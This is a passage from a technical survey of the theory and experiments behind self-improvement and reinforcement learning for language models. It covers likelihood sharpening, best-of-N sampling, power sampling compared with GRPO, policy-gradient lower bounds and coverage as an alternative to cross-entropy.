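If a response has probability p, it takes 1/p samples on average to see it once. Suppose the favourite response has probability 0.1 on 90% of prompts and 0.0001 on the other 10%. The coefficient averages 1/p over prompts, so it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009. The hard 10% of prompts contribute 1,000 of that. Averaging the probabilities first gives about 0.09, which wrongly suggests that eleven samples per prompt are enough.

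The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest self-reward. For a single prompt, it finds the favourite with probability at least 1 − ρ if N is at least log(1/ρ)/p. A 95% chance of success therefore takes about 30 samples on the easy prompts in the example and about 30,000 on the hard ones.

The coefficient is based on the response that the model rates highest, whether or not it is correct, so it differs from the chance that an external checker finds a correct answer among the samples. It also sets a requirement that is hard to meet for long responses. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.98, has a total probability of about 0.00004, and much of the remaining probability may belong to other wordings of the same solution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is strict, and they prove more general versions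 of their results that also count any response nearly as likely as the top-rated one, which can make the coefficient much smaller.

### How many samples sharpening needs

Their lower bound applies to a worst-case class of models Π. Any algorithm in the framework that gives the favourite response more than half the probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts needs, up to a constant factor, at least

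m = C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

samples, where C bounds the coverage coefficient and log|Π| measures how many different models the class contains.

The proof shows where the ε² comes from. Most of the time the learner draws the same easy prompt, which has only one possible response. A fraction of draws proportional to ε falls on a set of hard prompts. Each hard prompt has M possible responses, one of which is about twice as likely as any other, and knowing the most likely response to one prompt doesn't help identify it for another. Until the learner draws the most likely response, it can't tell which of the unseen responses it is, so it needs about M samples for each hard prompt. Because hard prompts are rare, M can be as large as C/ε without pushing the average above C, which gives one factor of 1/ε. The other factor arises because a learner that treats all prompts alike spends only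 about a fraction ε of its samples on the hard ones.

Fine-tuning on best-of-N responses nearly matches this bound. With probability at least 1 − ρ, it produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model from a number of samples of the order of

C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ · ε²)

which agrees with the lower bound apart from logarithms and the dependence on δ. The method draws about C_cov/ε responses per prompt, times a logarithmic factor. This is enough because at most a fraction ε of prompts can have a value of 1/p more than 1/ε times the average.

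That reasoning uses only the average, so the guarantee can require far more samples than a developer needs. In the example, a developer who accepts failure on the hard tenth of prompts needs only about 30 samples per prompt, but the formula with ε = 0.1 gives about 10,000, before the logarithmic factor. A large coverage coefficient therefore does not necessarily mean that self-training will fail on most prompts.

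A variant avoids some of the waste by sampling each prompt only until the number of samples reaches log(2/δ) divided by the highest probability of any response seen so far. With δ = 0.1, it draws about 30 responses to each easy prompt in the example and 30,000 to each hard one, for an average of about 3,000. A fixed N would have to be 30,000 for every prompt. Huang and colleagues prove that this variant changes the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε. The first lower bound does not apply because it covers only methods that draw a fixed number of samples per prompt.

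The guarantee for fine-tuning also requires that the network can represent the distribution of best-of-N responses. This requirement can fail even in a tiny model. In one example, the model's structure forces it to give two opening tokens equal probability, so neither can exceed one half. If the favourite response begins with one of them, training cannot raise that response's probability above one half. Best-of-N sampling from the model before fine-tuning has no such limit, because it changes no parameters.

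### How exploration can replace coverage

The reinforcement-learning version uses log π_base(y|x) as the reward in the KL-penalised objective. Its exact optimum is the power distribution with exponent 1 + 1/β, so a smaller β sharpens more.

This version needs a very small β to separate responses that are almost equally likely. If the two likeliest responses have probabilities of 0.100 and 0.099, their rewards differ by only 0.01. Making the first response 19 times as likely as the second would take an exponent of about 293, or a β of 0.0034. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it picks the likelier response whenever both are in the batch. The theorems for reinforcement learning therefore need a margin condition, which requires the most likely response to every prompt to be more likely than each alternative by at least a fixed factor above one.

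Huang and colleagues first analyse a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. Their version draws two responses per prompt from the base model and fits the policy to the difference in their rewards. The number of samples it needs grows with a coefficient at least as large as C_cov and with the inverse square of the margin. If all the training responses come from the base model, this guarantee still requires many samples when coverage is poor.

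The next method, a modified form of the XPO algorithm, keeps sampling as the policy changes and adds a bonus for exploration. The bound on its sample count contains the "sequential extrapolation coefficient" instead of C_cov. This coefficient describes how hard the class of models is to explore, and it is small when the learner can infer a lot about other responses from those it has seen.

The worked example is the linear softmax model, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of d known features, minus a constant for the prompt. A simplified calculation shows why this structure helps. If d + 1 responses to one prompt have suitably different features, subtracting one log-probability from the others removes the constant and leaves d equations for the d weights. The weights determine which response is most likely, even if nobody has sampled it. The number of possible responses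 can grow exponentially with d, and so can C_cov. In such cases best-of-N training needs exponentially many samples, while the exploring method needs only a number polynomial in d and the other parameters.

This does not contradict the lower bound, because the hard prompts used to prove it share no structure. XPO has slightly more access than the original framework allows, since it can query the probability of any response, including ones the base model did not produce. Huang and colleagues expect the worst-case bound to hold even with this extra access, which would mean that XPO's advantage comes from the structure of the model class.

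The theorem therefore qualifies the common reading of their work. Poor coverage is a barrier for a learner that only selects among the base model's samples, and for any learner when the class of models has no useful structure. In a favourable class, training can produce a model that usually gives a response the base model would not produce in any feasible number of samples. Measured by effective support, that response is new, even though it already scored highest under the base model and training used no outside information.

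It is unclear how far this applies to real language models. The theorem counts samples rather than computing time, and it assumes exact optimisation over the class of models. Its worked example is far simpler than the transformers behind current language models. In the worst case, the new coefficient can be as large as the coverage coefficient in the DPO analysis. Huang and colleagues call the linear result stylised, because anyone who could read the model's weights would scale them up instead. GRPO also usually runs without a comparable exploration bonus, so the theorem is evidence about what reinforcement learning could do with deliberate exploration, but it doesn't establish what the standard method does.

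### Fifty samples from the models of 2024

Huang and colleagues tested sharpening on seven models: four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5. All were instruction-tuned, so "base model" here means an instruction-tuned model. The six tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), grade-school word problems (GSM8K), true-or-false logic questions (ProntoQA), and multiple-choice questions in college biology, physics and chemistry. For each prompt, they sampled 50 responses, used a self-reward to choose one, and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding.

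The table shows the results for three ways of choosing, based on the figures in Huang and colleagues. The changes are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

| How the response is chosen | Improved, out of 42 model-task pairs | Mistral-7B on MATH | GPT-3.5 on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total log-probability | 24 | +26.1% | −11.8% |
| Highest log-probability per token | 32 | +28.6% | +1.2% |
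| Most common final answer | 40 | +72.2% | +18.2% |

Choosing the sample with the highest total log-probability, the self-reward used in the theorems, beat greedy decoding in 24 cases and lost in 18. The median change was a gain of under 2%. This method always beat a single ordinary sample, which is an easier baseline. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

The largest relative gain was 126.7%, for Llama-3.2-3B on physics, where the score rose from 14.7% with greedy decoding to about 33% with best-of-50. Some of this gain may come from avoiding malformed answers, since the greedy score was well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

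They give two reasons for the failures. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, were so poor at a task that their probabilities carried little information about correctness. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on word problems, the most likely responses were short and skipped the reasoning the problem needed. Dividing by length removes part of the bias towards short responses, which fits the better results in the table's second row.

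Taking the most common final answer worked best by a wide margin. This is also a kind of sharpening, but it adds up the probability of every response that reaches the same answer. A correct answer with a hundred possible derivations can therefore be the most common even if no single derivation is especially likely. For these models, the total probability of an answer revealed more useful hidden knowledge than the probability of any one response. The self-reward for which the theorems guarantee convergence did worst of the three.

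They also tested whether fine-tuning could make the gains permanent. For four model-task pairs that had shown promise in the sampling experiments, they trained the model on the most likely of 50 responses to each prompt, then drew ordinary samples from the trained model. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, accuracy rose by 19.2% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, 12.5% on ProntoQA and 1.8% on GSM8K, and by 8.9% for Mistral-7B on MATH, with an uncertainty of 5.6 points on the last. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, after a search over training settings, which tends to overstate a method's benefit. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply at first and took about 90% of the training steps to recover. The experiments support the claim that training can capture some of the benefit of repeated sampling, at least where sampling is already known to help.

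### Whether likelier responses are better

All the guarantees are about reaching the base model's most likely response, and none of them proves that this response is good. If the base model's most likely answer to 17 × 24 is 418, a model that always gives that answer can count as perfectly sharpened, even though the correct answer is 408. Huang and colleagues call it a "tacit assumption" that the most likely response is a useful form of hidden knowledge, and they rely on experiments to support it.

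Part of the evidence is that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones, clearly so in three of the four model-task pairs plotted. But the plots pool responses to different problems. Easy problems may have short, predictable solutions that the model also tends to get right, and this alone would produce the pattern. For sharpening to help, the likelier responses to the same problem must be correct more often. The best-of-50 experiments test this directly, and their results for total log-probability were mixed.

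Huang and colleagues note that methods that use outside feedback typically outperform those that don't. One such method is STaR, which keeps only reasoning that ends in a correct answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats the quality of the filter as a critical bottleneck and warns that a model that both writes and judges the responses may amplify its own biases.

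*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses repeated rounds of training in which the current model supplies both the reward, based on its own likelihoods, and the reference for the penalty. With a fixed external reward, the exponents of successive rounds add. If the reward is the current model's log-likelihood, they multiply, because each round raises the previous round's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, three exact rounds raise the original probabilities to the eighth power. In the 17 × 24 example, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.30 to 0.25, 0.11 and then 0.02. When the model's most probable answer is correct, the same compounding would make the model reliable just as quickly.

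A newer theory suggests how self-training might correct a wrong answer that the model favours. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies methods such as debate, in which a model improves its answers without outside supervision. It argues that these methods search for a set of answers across many prompts that is easy to compress, with each answer predictable from the others. Such a method could detect that 418 fits badly with 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, whereas likelihood sharpening cannot because it treats each prompt separately. Qiu and colleagues also prove that, among comparable methods, theirs optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy in semi-supervised learning, where only some of the examples have known answers. They describe their supporting experiments as preliminary, and a model whose errors agree with one another could still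 be coherent and wrong.

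## Sampling from a sharpened base model in place of training it

If reinforcement learning only sharpened a model's likelihoods, a developer could get the same benefit without training by sampling from the base model's power distribution with a suitable exponent α. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and reported accuracy close to GRPO's on mathematics, and sometimes better on other tasks, with no reward signal and no change to the model's parameters. Later experiments found smaller gains, and often none on hard competition problems. They also raised doubts about whether the samplers in these tests actually sample from the power distribution.

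### Why lowering the temperature is not enough

Sampling at temperature 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales at every step. The power distribution raises the probability of the whole response to the power α and rescales only once, so sampling at temperature 1/α does not reproduce it.

A variant of the greedy-decoding example shows the difference. A response starts with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4, but A now has six equally likely continuations and B only one. Each A response therefore has probability 0.1, and the B response has probability 0.4. With α = 2, the token-level weights are 0.6² = 0.36 for A and 0.4² = 0.16 for B, so the sampler picks A about 69% of the time. At the sequence level, the six A responses have a weight of 0.01 each, or 0.06 together, and the B response has a weight of 0.16, so the sampler picks B about 73%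 of the time.

Karan and Du argue that the sequence-level rule suits reasoning because a likely token can lead only to unlikely continuations. But the rule can also lower accuracy. Suppose the six A responses are six wordings of one correct solution and the B response is wrong. Then the base model is right 60% of the time, low-temperature sampling 69%, and the power distribution only 27%.

### How the sampler works

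Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because the rescaling constant is a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which needs only ratios of probabilities, so the constant cancels. The program picks a random position in the current response x, discards everything from there on, and has the model write a new ending. It then replaces x with the new response x′ with probability

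min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′|x)])

where p is the base model's probability and q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current response is x. The q terms correct for the fact that some responses come up as proposals more often than others.

In the example with A and B, suppose the base model rewrites the whole response each time. The ratio for a move from an A response to the B response is (0.16 × 0.1)/(0.01 × 0.4) = 4, so the program always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move a quarter of the time. After enough steps, it spends 73% of its time on B, which matches B's probability under the power distribution.

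Long responses can require exponentially many steps. Karan and Du therefore build the response in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 3,072. After adding each block, they run ten accept-or-reject steps over everything written so far. They set α to 4, which worked best in their tests, and sample proposals from the base model at temperature 0.25.

This rewriting takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, for an average response of 679 tokens. Karan and Du estimate that running the sampler over a set of problems takes roughly as much compute as one pass of GRPO training, with eight responses per problem, over a set of the same size. But a developer only has to train the model once, while the sampler uses the extra compute on every new question.

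### Scores against GRPO

Karan and Du tested three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, one of them instruction-tuned. The comparison models were trained with GRPO on the MATH training problems. MATH500 has 500 held-out problems of the same kind, HumanEval has the 164 programming problems used to test Codex, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

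| Model | Benchmark | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
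| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling brought both Qwen models within four points of GRPO. Most of the gain came from the lower temperature (19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13 of the 21 for Qwen2.5-7B). Sequence-level sharpening added the rest, about six and eight points respectively.

The wins over GRPO are weaker evidence. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so we can't tell from the HumanEval scores whether power sampling would match a model trained on programming. GRPO barely improved Phi-3.5's mathematics scores and lowered its programming scores, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The two Qwen base models also have identical scores on HumanEval and on GPQA, possibly because of a copying error.

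### Faster samplers, and whether they reach the target

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, found a way to avoid the repeated rewriting. They show that the power distribution chooses each token with a probability proportional to

p(token)^α · ζ(token)

where ζ adds up, over all continuations after that token, the probability of the continuation raised to the power α. The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling, and ζ corrects for what comes later. In the example with A and B, ζ is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 for A and 1 for B. The weights are therefore 0.36/6 = 0.06 and 0.16, as before.

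Since ζ is also the average of p^(α−1) over the base model's continuations, a program can estimate it by sampling them. Ji and colleagues consider the eight most likely candidates at each step, sample eight continuations for each, and correct for the bias from dividing one estimate by another. To save time, they work in blocks and limit how far ahead they look. In the setting where MCMC was slowest, their method cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes.

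With Qwen2.5-7B, the faster method scored 70.8% on MATH500, almost the same as MCMC, but on HumanEval it scored 75.6% and MCMC scored 62.2%. Both methods had the same target distribution and the same α, so if both had sampled from it accurately, their scores would differ only by noise. A gap of 13 points is large for noise, even with only 164 problems, so at least one of the methods probably did not sample accurately from the target.

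Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that both did. In their diagnostics, the MCMC sampler at high α rarely accepted a proposal unless it was likelier than the current response, so it moved towards likely responses and then got stuck. In the method of Ji and colleagues, the terms in the average differ so much in size that the largest one determines the estimate, so the sampler effectively picks the candidate with the single likeliest continuation.

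They also examined *Power-SMC* (2026), which reports accuracy comparable to MCMC's at 7 to 40 times the speed. The method writes many partial responses in parallel, periodically copying those with high weights and dropping the others. In a run with 64 partial responses, about eight held nearly all the weight within 64 tokens, and the final 64 came from only six distinct beginnings.

Talwar and colleagues then tried a cruder procedure that isn't designed to match the power distribution. It generates 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps only copies of the four most likely. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC*. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from selecting likely responses, and sampling them in the right proportions seems to add little.

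Better samplers may get closer to the target. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to choosing the rewriting position uniformly at random. The power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens, so their sampler concentrates its rewriting there.

### Training towards each objective

Training is an alternative to the samplers. Mittal and colleagues trained models on four objectives using their framework, which covers both reward reweighting and likelihood sharpening.

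| Objective | Reward | Penalty pulls towards | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-reward learning | Correct answer | No penalty | Any policy that is always correct |
| Tilted sampling | Correct answer | Power distribution | Power distribution reweighted by the task reward |
| Distribution sharpening | Log-probability under the base model | No penalty | The base model's likeliest response |
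| Tempered sampling | None | Power distribution | Power distribution |

Mittal and colleagues started from three instruction-tuned models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on MATH problems, and Qwen3-4B on DeepScaleR, a harder mathematics set. They tested Qwen3-4B on problems from the AIME and HMMT, two competitions for strong school students. They also ran two methods that need no training: power sampling, and beam search, which keeps the few likeliest partial responses at each step. The table gives their single-attempt accuracy in percent.

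| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Power sampling (α = 4) | 65.8 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Distribution sharpening, stopped early | 63.5 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Distribution sharpening, end of training | 19.6 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
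| Task reward, end of training | 66.9 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

On Math-500, sharpening without training was competitive, and beam search scored higher than training on the task reward. On the competition problems, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling. Training for likelihood did better if it was stopped in time, but training on the task reward scored higher on all three tests.

The power-sampling figures for the hard problems may be too low. At α = 1 the power distribution is the base distribution, so the sampler should score the same as ordinary sampling. It scored 47.7% on Math-500 instead of 58.3%, and 22.4% on AIME 2024 instead of 29.5%. Something in the implementation or settings therefore lowered accuracy even without sharpening.

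However, a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models with GRPO and ran Karan and Du's power sampler on the same models. On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6, but about 10 points lower than GRPO. On the AIME, it gave no consistent gain. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, for example, it scored 16.7%, compared with 20.0% for greedy decoding and 26.7% for GRPO. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% with ordinary sampling to 22% with power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled.

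### Why sharpening collapsed

In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, the reward for likelihood kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The training worked, but likelihood was a bad target because short responses tend to have higher likelihood whatever their quality. A 300-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A five-token reply with a probability of only 0.01 per token has a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so it is about 5,000 times more likely.

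To test this explanation, Mittal and colleagues trained on responses of a fixed length and calculated the likelihood past the point where a response would normally end, so that short answers had no advantage. Qwen2.5-3B then finished training at 60.0% on Math-500 instead of 19.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B at 44.5% instead of 1.9%. Both still scored below the versions trained with a task reward, which reached 65.8% and 50.6%, so the bias towards short responses explains the collapse but not the whole gap.

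Milder sharpening was safer. With tempered sampling at α = 1.25 and no task reward, Qwen3-4B finished training at 35.2% on AIME 2024 and 15.3% on HMMT, both well above its base scores. The HMMT score was close to the 16.6% reached with the task reward. Training that raises likelihood can therefore help on hard problems too, if it does not raise it far.

Talwar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to match the power distribution at α = 4. The base Qwen2.5-7B model collapsed into very short responses. The instruction-tuned version improved on low-temperature sampling, from 75.4% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. They suggest that instruction tuning fixes a model's response length more firmly. Both groups conclude that samplers avoid the collapse because they stop well before reaching the target distribution.

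### What equal scores can show

When power sampling matches GRPO on a benchmark, the base model's own probabilities contained enough information to pick out good answers to those problems, since the sampler sees no correct answers (though α was chosen partly based on accuracy). Matching accuracy does not establish that GRPO produces the power distribution, because very different distributions can have the same accuracy. For example, in the experiments of Ji and colleagues with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking the most common answer among 16 samples scored 78.9% on MATH500 and GRPO scored 78.5%, but these similar scores do not imply that GRPO taught the model to take votes.

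Other measurements show that the distributions differ. Karan and Du plotted the likelihood per token of each method's responses under the base model. GRPO's responses clustered tightly at the top of the range, while those from power sampling were more spread out. Ji and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 100 problems and found that 83% of GRPO's answers were duplicates, compared with 63% for their sampler. Power sampling also kept more of the base model's advantage when many attempts are allowed. These results are compatible with GRPO being a stronger kind of sharpening, since its responses were likely under the base model.

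Comparing individual responses would be more informative than comparing benchmark scores, because two models with identical scores could differ completely in how log(π/π_base) varies across responses. Under the power distribution, log(π/π_base) increases linearly with log π_base, with slope α − 1, whether or not the response is correct. Under exact reward reweighting with a 0/1 reward, it has one value for all correct responses to a prompt and a lower value for all wrong ones.

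Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a test, at the level of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the responses but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making every response begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to reach 13.2%. When they kept that opening but used the base model's top choice at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Most of the gain beyond the opening therefore depended on tokens that the base model did not rank first. The responses with substituted tokens were also nearly twice as long as the base model's, whereas training for likelihood made responses shorter. These results count against likelihood sharpening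 as an account of GRPO's gains on hard problems, but they fit reward reweighting, which can raise the probability of a less likely token when it leads to correct answers.

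## Policy gradients and answers the base model almost never gives

Reward reweighting can make a rare correct answer common, but a policy gradient method must first sample the answer and score it. If the model almost never gives that answer, the training run may end before this happens. Recent theoretical work builds on this observation to prove lower bounds on the amount of training needed. In the worst case, this amount grows exponentially with the length of the answer, although rewards for partial answers can make it roughly proportional to the length.

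### How often training sees a correct answer

The theory assumes bounded exploration, meaning that a learner can sample only a limited number of responses and gets rewards only for those. Training can still change the probability of other responses through the shared parameters, but the rewards those responses would have earned don't affect training.

If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, a group of eight responses contains at least one correct response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8.

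| Success rate p | Chance of a correct response in a group of 8 | Average number of groups until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 125,000 |

With GRPO and a 0/1 reward, a group of eight responses that all fail contributes nothing to the policy gradient. In ten passes over a set of problems, a developer has a 55% chance of seeing at least one success on a problem the model solves with probability 0.01, but only a 0.008% chance if that probability is one in a million. Larger groups don't help much, since the first success still takes a million responses on average.

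This arithmetic ignores the effect of training on other problems. Training on easier problems may raise the success rate on a harder one, which would make the first success come sooner. The theorems below concern how much of this improvement is guaranteed.

### The cost of scoring only finished answers

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a model simple enough for exact proofs. Each response has N tokens from a vocabulary of k. A fixed function φ converts the prompt and the text so far, including a candidate for the next token, into a list of numbers called features. The model's probability for token y_i is then proportional to

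exp(w · φ(x, y_1, …, y_i))

where w is a list of weights. Training changes only w, as if a developer had frozen every layer of a transformer except the last. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, and the outcome reward is 1 if the whole response matches it and 0 otherwise.

They also assume a margin condition. Some set of weights w\*, scaled to length one, must give the correct next token a score at least γ higher than any other token's at every position that follows a correct beginning. The features have length at most one, so γ measures how clearly they separate correct tokens from incorrect ones. Multiplying w\* by a large enough number makes the correct response almost certain, so a good model exists, and training can fail only by not finding suitable weights.

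The basic policy gradient in this analysis multiplies each update by the reward, so only correct responses change the weights. The update after a success is the same one that supervised training would make on an example labelled with the correct response. In effect, the learner does supervised training but has to guess its own labels. If it samples the correct response with probability α, each label costs about 1/α guesses. Supervised training in this setting needs about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples to reach an average error of ε, so policy gradient training needs about 1/(αγ²ε) samples. (These formulas leave out constants and logarithms.)

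Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cut this cost by searching only when necessary. The current model answers each prompt first. If it is wrong, the learner draws up to m further responses, each either from the base model or, with equal chance, uniformly at random. A model that learns from the labels it finds makes only about 1/γ² mistakes in total, so most prompts need no search. The number of reward queries falls to about

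(m + 1/ε) / γ²

with m set to about 1/α. For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001, that is 110,000 queries, compared with 10 million for the simpler method.

In reality α varies from prompt to prompt, and what matters is how low it gets on the prompts the developer can't afford to fail. The likelihood quantile captures this. For a tolerated error ε, it is the highest α such that the base model gives the correct response a probability of α or less on at most a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose that probability is 0.1 on 90% of prompts and 0.0001 on the rest. A developer who tolerates 20% error can ignore the hard prompts, so the quantile is 0.1 and m is about 10. At a tolerated error of 5%, the quantile drops to 0.0001 and m rises to 10,000. (The coverage coefficient for self-reward, by contrast, averages over all prompts and has no such tolerance.)

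On prompts where the base model does no better than random guessing, the probability of the correct response is k^−N, where k is the vocabulary size and N is the response length. For a response of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10, m would then be 10^20. Post-training needs few queries to reduce the error to the level at which the likelihood quantile drops sharply, but reducing it further can take exponentially many. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this jump the base model barrier.

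### Why better pretraining does not remove the barrier

A better training algorithm would not help in the worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, for some base models and sets of features, the number of reward queries any algorithm needs is about 1/γ² divided by the likelihood quantile. This holds even if the algorithm can try the same prompt repeatedly and choose each response based on earlier rewards. Their own method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

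Another of their theorems shows that, for some distributions of prompts, better pretraining cannot give the hard prompts a small but usable probability of success. If the number of labelled pretraining examples is below about 1/(γ²ε), any method that produces a model of this linear kind can end up with a likelihood quantile of at most k^−N at error ε. With many more examples than that, ordinary supervised training achieves an error of about ε, so reinforcement learning can add little.

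An example shows how both halves can hold. If γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 10,000 examples. Suppose that 99% of prompts are of one easy type, and the remaining 1% are split equally among 100 rare types with nothing in common. Each rare type then accounts for one in 10,000 prompts. After 5,000 examples, about 61% of the rare types have not appeared in the learner's data, which therefore contain no information about their answers. The probabilities of the k^N possible responses to such a prompt sum to one, so at least one response has a probability no higher than k^−N, and in the worst case that response is the correct one.

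In this illustration, the model solves a problem either almost always or almost never. Reinforcement learning is most useful between those extremes, on problems that the model solves once in ten or once in a thousand attempts. Real language models face many such problems, which is why their pass@k keeps rising with k. The theorem shows that pretraining does not guarantee these intermediate success rates, but pretraining on ordinary text may still produce them.

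The results of a synthetic experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu match the theory's predictions. The experiment used 128-token responses, a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and prompts in 32 clusters. After pretraining, the correct response had a probability below 10^−12 on four clusters. Policy gradient training with an outcome reward, over 4,000 steps of 1,024 prompts, left all four near zero, while clusters with higher starting probabilities improved. At one response per prompt, each cluster received about 128,000 attempts, so sampling had no realistic chance of producing a correct response on the four. They could improve only through transfer from other clusters. The design limited such transfer, because the prompt clusters pointed in nearly perpendicular directions and shared only a rule for how each token depends on the one before.

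They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on MATH-500, using 64 responses per problem. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile when the tolerated error was large, but below some error level the estimate was zero for both models. This is weak evidence of a barrier in real models, because a problem with a 3% success rate produces no success in 64 attempts about 14% of the time, and the sampling settings discarded unlikely tokens.

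Assuming a single correct response also overstates the barrier for most mathematics problems. A checker that reads only the final number accepts every derivation that reaches the correct answer, so the relevant α is their total probability. That total may be substantial even if every exact wording has a probability below 10^−12. Treating features as frozen is another simplification, because a transformer can form new features during training, and what it learns on one problem may carry over to another it has never solved.

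### Why coverage matters more than cross-entropy

If the success of post-training depends on rare correct answers, developers need to measure how well pretraining provides those answers. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability the model assigns to text from its data source. For a fixed source, cross-entropy ranks models in the same order as their KL divergence from the source.

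Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a different measure. Let π be a distribution of good responses and π̂ the pretrained model. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N, for a response y drawn from π

Cov_N is the share of good responses that the model produces at least N times too rarely, so lower is better. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling with a task reward to approach the performance of π. If each prompt has one correct response, Cov_N is the share of prompts on which the model gives that response a probability of 1/N or less. The likelihood quantile inverts this relationship by giving the probability that corresponds to a given share of prompts.

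KL divergence is the average of log(π/π̂), so a few extreme failures can dominate it. Suppose model A makes every good response 20 times too rare, while model B gives 99% of them the right probability and makes the other 1% too rare by a factor of e^400. The KL divergence is about 3 for A and 4 for B, so A looks better. But B is better if you can draw ten samples, because Cov_10 is 1 for A and 0.01 for B. With 100 samples, A is better, because Cov_100 is 0 for A and still 0.01 for B. Which model is better to train from therefore depends on the number of samples, which KL divergence doesn't take into account.

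KL divergence also adds up over tokens, so a model that differs from its data source by 0.01 nats per token differs by 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. A simple bound based on KL divergence then gives about e^100 as the number of samples needed to come within 0.1 of the best reward, which is useless as a prediction. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training can achieve good coverage without this dependence on length. Their argument uses the logarithm in the training objective. If a model makes a training response N times less likely than it should be, the log-likelihood of that example falls by log N. A model that did this on many examples would fit the data worse than the true distribution does, so training would not have selected it.

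They tested the idea by training models on a graph reasoning task. KL divergence improved steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. KL divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to response length, while coverage did not change.

The experiment measured success under repeated sampling, not after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues state that nobody yet knows the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to work. A developer also cannot compute the coverage profile directly, because that requires the true probability of each response under the data source. Chen and colleagues suggest instead comparing saved versions of a model and choosing the one that least often gives a held-out example a probability at least N times lower than another version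 does.

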